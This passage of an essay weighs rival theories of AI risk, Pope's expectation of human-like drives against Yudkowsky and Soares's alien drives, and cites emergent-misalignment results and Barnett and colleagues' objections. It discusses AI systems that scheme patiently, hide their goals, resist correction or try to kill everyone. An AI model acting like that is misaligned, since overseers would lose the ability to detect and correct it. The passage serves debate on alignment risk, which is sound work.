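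Emergent misalignment fits neither view well. Experimenters trained a model to write insecure code, and it also praised enslaving humanity, so they got more than they trained for. But the extra effects had a recognisably human pattern, and Zhang and colleagues could partly predict them from the model before that training. That counts against the claim that such results are practically impossible to foresee.

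### What each side would predict

Both theories predict that present systems will mostly behave well with ordinary users, so more ordinary use won't show which theory is right. Their predictions differ for less ordinary cases.

Pope expects training to instil a goal more easily the more examples there are of people pursuing it. Ordinary decency should then be far easier to teach than Yudkowsky's test task of duplicating a strawberry at the cellular level without destroying the world, because nobody has written about wanting only to duplicate a strawberry. Yudkowsky thinks both are beyond present methods. The human-drives theory also implies that separately trained models will behave alike in situations unlike their training, and that they will have familiar human faults. The alien-drives theory implies that the models will behave differently from one another, and that some will work hard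 for things no person would want. Developers can look for either result now, although a clever enough system might hide the second.

It is harder to test early how systems will behave as they gain power. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the period when an AI is too weak to resist correction from the later period when it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only in the first period, but those ideas must work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp divide. Microsoft can't easily be switched off but also can't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to spend time at similar levels of power. During that time, they argue, people will see problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5, when each new model followed instructions far better than the one before.

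The book replies with a story in which people try to enslave young dragons. It makes little difference how slowly the dragons grow, because the adults will one day turn on their keepers together. Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about dragons. That is fair, but the story does show that a long period of middling power, on which their own case relies, helps only if bad aims become apparent during it. A system with ordinary human failings, such as impatience or greed, would probably reveal its aims in that time, but a patient schemer would not.
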